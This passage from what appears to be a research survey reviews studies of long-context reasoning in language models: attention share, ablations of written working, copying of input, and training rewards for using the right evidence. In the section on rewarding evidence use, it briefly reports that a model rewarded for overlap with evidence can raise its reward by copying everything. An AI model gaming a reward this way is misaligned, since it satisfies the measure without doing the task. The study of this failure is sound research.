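A direct test could lower the attention that the Standard version of Llama-3-8B gives to the last third of a book, not counting the question, while keeping the attention sink unchanged. If a head gives the last third 30% of the attention not going to the question or the sink, subtracting 0.39 from the scores of the tokens in that third would reduce the share to 22.5%. Researchers could choose the reduction to match NExtLong's share and measure how much of NExtLong's improvement on LongQA appears. They could also raise NExtLong's share to the Standard level and check whether its advantage disappears. If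 neither change had much effect on accuracy, the lower share would probably be a by-product of better retrieval.

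## From reliance on distant text to reasoning over it

Of the five versions of Llama-3-8B that Gao and colleagues compared, the one trained on NExtLong data gave the least attention to the last third of a book and answered questions about books best. It is tempting to conclude that a model reasons better over long inputs when it relies less on nearby text. That conclusion takes four steps:

1. The model gives less attention to the last third of the input.
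2. Its answer therefore depends less on the last third.
3. Its answer therefore depends more on the distant evidence, rather than on distant distractors or memory.
4. The model therefore reasons better over long inputs.

Each inference in this chain can fail. For example, a larger attention sink lowers the last third's share of attention without changing what the answer depends on. Written reasoning can cause the opposite mistake by making a model that uses distant text well seem to depend only on nearby text.

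### Answering from written notes

When a model copies a distant fact into its notes and answers from them, the notes become the nearest text. Suppose the notes run to 2,000 tokens and include a fact from chapter 2, "Jonas hid the money under the mill". Most of the attention that matters for the answer then falls on the last 2,000 tokens, and deleting chapter 2 but keeping the notes barely changes the answer. Attention share and the removal test would both suggest that the model relies heavily on nearby text, even though the fact came from distant text.

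Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, measured how local this dependence can be. The study used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of its later training. The models added four-digit and six-digit numbers and wrote out their working. Dalton divided the working into steps, such as a sentence or a bullet point, blocked all attention to one step, and measured how much the predictions for later text changed. The text itself stayed fixed. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions don't change:

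D = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v)), summed over every possible next token v

Here p(v) is the normal probability of token v, and q(v) is its probability with the step blocked. The table gives the average change in nats per token:

| Latest training stage | Next step | 11 or more steps later | Answer, blocking a step in the first four-fifths | Answer, blocking a step in the last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
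| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.75 | 0.01 | at most 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Learning from preferred answers | 1.32 | 0.02 | at most 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.42 | 0.02 | at most 0.11 | 0.49 |

Blocking a step had a large effect on the next one and almost none on much later steps. But an early step can still affect later ones indirectly, by determining what the model writes next, which determines what it writes after that. A test that keeps the later text fixed can't detect this indirect effect.

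Dalton also let the models write new text while the block stayed in place. Blocking a single statement that applied a carry did little more damage than blocking a random step, probably because the model could read the carry from the previous statement. Blocking both statements lowered the final model's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while blocking a random pair lowered it to 78.6%. These percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so the test probably used only 28 problems.

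Written working can also mislead a model. In ten cases, the fine-tuned model reached a wrong answer when it wrote out its working, although both it and the final model could solve the problem without any. When Dalton gave both models this faulty working, the fine-tuned model repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final model seven times. The addition problems fit on one line, so the study is evidence about how models use their own working, but not about how they use long documents.

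Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, tested a more extreme arrangement with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The long document stays outside the model's input, the model reads parts of it with a tool, and the system frequently compacts the model's history. They report little or no loss of accuracy across a broad range of long-input tasks. A model working this way might answer the question about Jonas when chapter 2 is no longer in its input. Its attention to chapter 2 would then be zero, but its answer would still depend on the chapter through a note.

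### Distant evidence, distractors and memory

A model that attends less to the last third of its input must attend more to the rest, but the effects measured in a removal test have no fixed total. Removing the last third can start to matter less without removing chapter 2 mattering more.

Suppose that before training, removing the last third lowers the log-probability of a model's answer by 0.8 nats, and that after training the effect is only 0.2 nats. The other effects could change in several ways:

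| | Remove last third | Remove chapter 2 | Remove chapter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| After, using the burial in chapter 2 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| After, misled by a well in chapter 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| After, answering from memory | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A tester who removes only the last third would see the same improvement each time. The model that uses chapter 5 depends more on distant text, but on the wrong part of it.

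Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, found that reasoning models often draw heavily on irrelevant parts of a long input. They gave seven models arithmetic problems with the necessary facts scattered among thousands of other numerical statements. They then measured how much of each model's written reasoning repeated the input word for word:

overlap = sequences of n tokens in the reasoning that also occur in the input / all sequences of n tokens in the reasoning

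With n = 3, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overlap, which rose from 20.0% with 8K inputs to 29.7% with 64K inputs. For Qwen-3.5-Plus, it rose from 41.5% to 70.8%. In a test that asked for the most frequent words in a long list, a smaller Qwen model copied the list until it reached its 16,000-token reply limit and never gave an answer.

Copying can be useful, since a note about the mill is partly a copy of chapter 2. So Fang and colleagues used ten-token sequences to measure the reasoning's overlap with the necessary facts separately from its overlap with everything else. When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly, its reasoning repeated more of the necessary facts and less of the rest than when it answered wrongly. The ratio of the first overlap to the second was also typically higher for correct answers in five of the six other models. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which copied little of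 either.

DeepSeek-V3.2 got 55–64% of the 64K problems right when less than 40% of its reasoning was copied text. With more copying, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the reasoning grew from about 21,000 tokens to over 58,000. The pattern held among problems with the same number of steps, so the length of the calculation doesn't explain it. But the copying could be a result of the model's difficulty rather than its cause, because a model that can't find the facts it needs may copy more text while it searches.

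### Finding the evidence and still failing

A model that depends on the right passage may still not reason well with it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems that models can usually solve and split each into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to about 30,000 tokens of essays in between. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure.

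Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly with 30,000 tokens of input, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. The 30 problems it failed to recite could account for at most 3 percentage points of that. In an even simpler task, adding three of 50 listed numbers, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 37% with about 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by only 8 points. Across all the tasks and models, Du and colleagues report drops of 13.9% to 85%.

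The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues also blocked all attention to the filler. The models could then attend only to the evidence and the question, just as they would with a short input, except that the question's position number was up to 30,000 higher:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | Change with 30,000 blocked tokens | Mistral-7B, no filler | Change with 30,000 blocked tokens |
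|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% | −50.0 | 66.0% | −34.0 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 86.1% | −19.6 | 64.5% | −15.1 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | −21.1 | 53.8% | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3% | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.9 |

The models did not attend to irrelevant text in this test, but their accuracy still fell, probably because of how they encode long distances. However, they had probably never seen an input with a huge gap in it, which may explain some of the drop. On the programming task, Llama lost 50 points with blocked filler but only 19.4 with the same number of blank spaces.

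In another version, the blank spaces came first, and the evidence was right beside the question at the end of the input. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. These errors can't come from relying too much on nearby text, because all the useful text was nearby.

The models recited the evidence in a separate prompt, so they may have found it there but missed it while solving the problem. That can't explain every error, though. In one published example, the model calculated that x2 equals 100, then refused to calculate x3 because it supposedly had no value for x2. This is a failure to use information correctly after finding it, like the misread idioms in He and colleagues' test.

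Larger models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly and lost less than 4 points on the multiple-choice questions. These are older models too, so we can't tell from these results how much length alone affects current ones.

Du and colleagues address the problem by having the model recite the evidence, then start again with only the recited text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model did better when it relied entirely on nearby text, because that text now contained what it needed.

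### Comparing full inputs with short ones

A short input with the same evidence as a long one shows how well a model reasons when it doesn't have to search. Li, Saparina and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning*, used such short inputs for both testing and training. Their method, ProxyCoT, first trains a model on the short inputs by reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts more likely. It then collects the model's reasoning on these inputs and trains the model to produce the same reasoning when given the full ones.

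They used two sets of questions. SciTrek asks about collections of scientific articles, and HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The full inputs average about 80,000 tokens, and the short ones 659 and 301 tokens, respectively. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and test | Short, before | Full, before | Gap, before | Short, after | Full, after | Gap, after |
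|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, SciTrek | 67.2 | 30.8 | 36.4 | 88.5 | 46.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma3-4B, SciTrek | 34.2 | 3.0 | 31.2 | 69.8 | 43.7 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 91.3 | 44.5 | 46.8 | 92.1 | 52.7 | 39.4 |

Scores on full inputs rose in all three comparisons but remained well below scores on short inputs. On SciTrek, the gap for Qwen3-4B widened because its score on short inputs rose more. Its full-input score still increased as a share of its short-input score, from 46% to 53%. A much larger Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, had a similar gap, scoring 85.6 on short inputs and 48.8 on full ones.

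The SciTrek gap isn't entirely due to length. SciTrek's short inputs contain facts such as "There are 2 authors", whereas a model reading the full articles has to count the authors itself. HotpotQA is a fairer comparison because its short inputs consist of sentences from the articles.

Li and colleagues also tested the models after only the first stage of training. Qwen3-4B's score on short SciTrek inputs rose from 67.2 to 91.5, but its score on full inputs fell from 30.8 to 29.0. Gemma3-4B's score rose from 34.2 to 88.5 on short inputs, but only from 3.0 to 8.0 on full ones. The models had become much better at reasoning from the evidence, but could barely apply that skill to long inputs until they were trained on them.

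### Broad, scattered and multi-step evidence

Two inputs of the same length can also make very different demands on a model. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, assembled 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, with inputs of 32K to 256K tokens. They describe each question by three properties:

scope = tokens of evidence / all tokens

dispersion = other tokens between the first and last pieces of evidence / all other tokens

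depth = number of operations on the longest chain from evidence to answer

Suppose answering who could have dug up Jonas's money requires 200 tokens from the start of each of chapters 2, 9 and 16. The scope is 600 of 120,000 tokens, or 0.5%. Of the other 119,400 tokens, 55,600 lie between the first and last passages, so the dispersion is 47%. The depth is 2 if the model looks up the three facts independently and then combines them in one step.

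Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models, and estimated how much scores fell when the input went from fairly short to fairly long for its source (from the 25th to the 75th percentile). They compared questions that were low and high on each property, using the same percentiles:

| Property | Change in score when low | Change in score when high | Difference | 
|---|---|---|---|
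| Scope | −0.75 | −1.64 | −0.90 |
| Dispersion | −1.13 | −2.01 | −0.88 |
| Depth | −1.16 | −1.82 | −0.66 |

Longer inputs were associated with larger losses when the evidence was broad or dispersed. The result for depth is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval, −1.43 to 0.10, includes zero. Depth was also hard to measure. Two language models estimated it for every question but agreed in only 65.6% of cases, and measurement errors could hide a real effect.

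Greater depth was associated with lower scores at any given length, by 1.60 points between the same percentiles. All of these differences are small. They also come from comparing existing questions, which may differ in other ways, so they don't establish what would happen if someone lengthened an input or scattered its evidence.

Evidence can be equally dispersed at different distances from the question. If the three passages moved to chapters 15, 22 and 29, their dispersion would stay the same, but two of them would now be in the last third. A model that had learned to neglect the last third would miss two of the facts it needed. The more widely the evidence is spread, the less sense it makes to reward a model for neglecting any one part of the input.

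### Rewarding the use of evidence

Training can instead reward a model for using the right passages, wherever they are. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each question, and attempts with higher rewards become more likely. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) argue in *LongRLVR* that rewarding only correct answers teaches a model too little about which passages to use.

They have the model list the passages it considers relevant before it answers. If it lists passage j with probability p, the reward for correct answers gives it a limited incentive to list that passage more often:

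learning signal ≤ p(1 − p) · δ · P

Here δ is the most that adding the passage can raise the expected reward, and P is the probability that the model has already listed the other passages that make this one useful. Suppose a question requires chapters 2, 9 and 16, and the model lists each one independently with a probability of 10%. For chapter 2, P is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the signal is at most 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.01 · δ, or 0.0009δ. A separate reward of δ for each correct passage would add 0.09δ, a hundred times as much.

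In practice, Chen and colleagues score the list with a formula that combines precision (the share of listed passages that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant passages that are listed):

F = 5 · precision · recall / (4 · precision + recall)

total reward = answer + 0.1 · F + 0.9 · answer · F

The answer counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A right answer with a perfect list earns 2, a wrong answer with a perfect list earns 0.1, and a right answer with no relevant passages in its list earns 1. Listing all thirty chapters when only three are relevant gives an F of 0.36.

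This training raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents, from 40.2 to 46.5, while training with the answer reward alone produced a score of 39.8. Rewarding a smaller model only for its list improved its results at first, but they later declined, so learning to find the evidence was not enough. The list also doesn't prove that the answer came from the passages it names, because a model could name chapter 2 and then answer from memory.

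Fang and colleagues apply the reward to the written reasoning itself:

reward = answer + 0.1 · overlap with evidence − 0.3 · overlap with distractors

They trained three Qwen3.5 models on inputs of 16K to 32K tokens. The 9-billion-parameter model's average scores on five tests of up to 128K tokens show why the penalty matters:

| Reward during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 59.2 |
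| Correct answer | 70.2 |
| Correct answer and overlap with evidence | 61.9 |
| Correct answer, overlap with evidence, penalty for distractors | 74.8 |

Without a penalty, a model can raise its reward by copying everything, since that includes the evidence. On one test, adding the overlap reward lengthened a larger model's reasoning from 2,808 tokens to 5,727, and adding the penalty as well cut it to 2,066. On 32K inputs, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 72.0 with the penalty but no overlap reward, compared with 78.5 when it was rewarded only for correct answers. Word-for-word overlap is a crude measure of whether a model uses the evidence, because a model gets no credit for putting the evidence in its own words.

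These rewards can't teach a model to combine facts if one passage is enough to answer the question. Suppose chapter 20 of the novel contains the line "Only the ferryman could have taken the money". A model that finds this line doesn't need the hiding place, the witness or the date of the fire. In *MAVEN*, Gao and Marttinen (2026) selected training questions from the LongRLVR collection that required several passages and filtered out those with such shortcuts. This filtering doesn't rule out answers from memory, which Qin and colleagues addressed separately by removing questions that a model could answer without the document.

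MAVEN lets the model add passages to a list, drop them and link pairs of them before it answers. A second, fixed model scores a set of passages E by how much it lowers the loss on the correct answer:

value(E) = (loss without passages − loss with E) / loss without passages

If the loss falls from 2 nats to 0.5, the value is 0.75. Linking passages a and b earns a reward only if they are worth more together than separately:

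link reward = value(all) − value(without a) − value(without b) + value(without both)

Suppose the model has listed only these two passages. If they are useless individually but worth 0.75 together, the reward is 0.75. If either alone is worth 0.75 and having both adds nothing, the formula gives −0.75, which MAVEN counts as zero. MAVEN therefore rewards links between complementary passages but not redundant ones.

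On LongBench v2, the three models scored 3.2 to 4.0 points higher when trained this way than with the best alternative, which in each case also rewarded finding the right passages. But the value of a passage depends on how much it helps the second model, and the model in training might still reach its answer another way.

### Testing the three models when they write first

Suppose the three models from the novel example now write notes before answering. One reads chapter 2, one guesses from the recap in chapter 27, and one remembers the book. All three write "Jonas hid the money under the mill" and then answer "under the mill". The last two could cite chapter 2 in their notes without having used it.

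Attention at the moment of answering won't distinguish them, because all three attend to their notes. Editing the novel helps only if the tester also deletes the old notes and lets the model write new ones:

| Edit | Reads chapter 2 | Guesses from the recap | Remembers the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change "mill" to "well" in the notes only | well | well | well |
| Change "mill" to "well" in chapter 2, keep the old notes | mill | mill | mill |
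| Change "mill" to "well" in chapter 2, write new notes | well | mill | mill |

Deleting the recap still distinguishes the other two models, provided they write new notes. The table assumes that each model relies on its notes without checking them against the novel. A model that does check them might detect the mismatch in the first two tests. Because new notes vary between attempts, the tester should repeat each edit, perhaps 20 times, and compare how often each answer appears.

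A tester with access to the weights can also measure attention or gradient influence at the point where "mill" first appears in the notes. For the model that reads chapter 2, that influence should come largely from the burial scene. Blocking attention to chapter 2 while the model writes its notes should change the notes, but blocking it only during the answer should have little effect.

Testing reasoning requires a question whose answer depends on several passages, such as who could have dug up the money before the fire. The model should answer it once with the whole novel and once with only the passages from chapters 2, 9 and 16. If it fails even with the short input, the problem is probably its reasoning. If it fails only with the whole novel, its notes can help show why. Notes that lack the date of the fire suggest that the model didn't find it, while notes with all three facts and a wrong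 conclusion suggest that it failed to combine them. The tester can then change the date of the fire and see whether the model names the new culprit.
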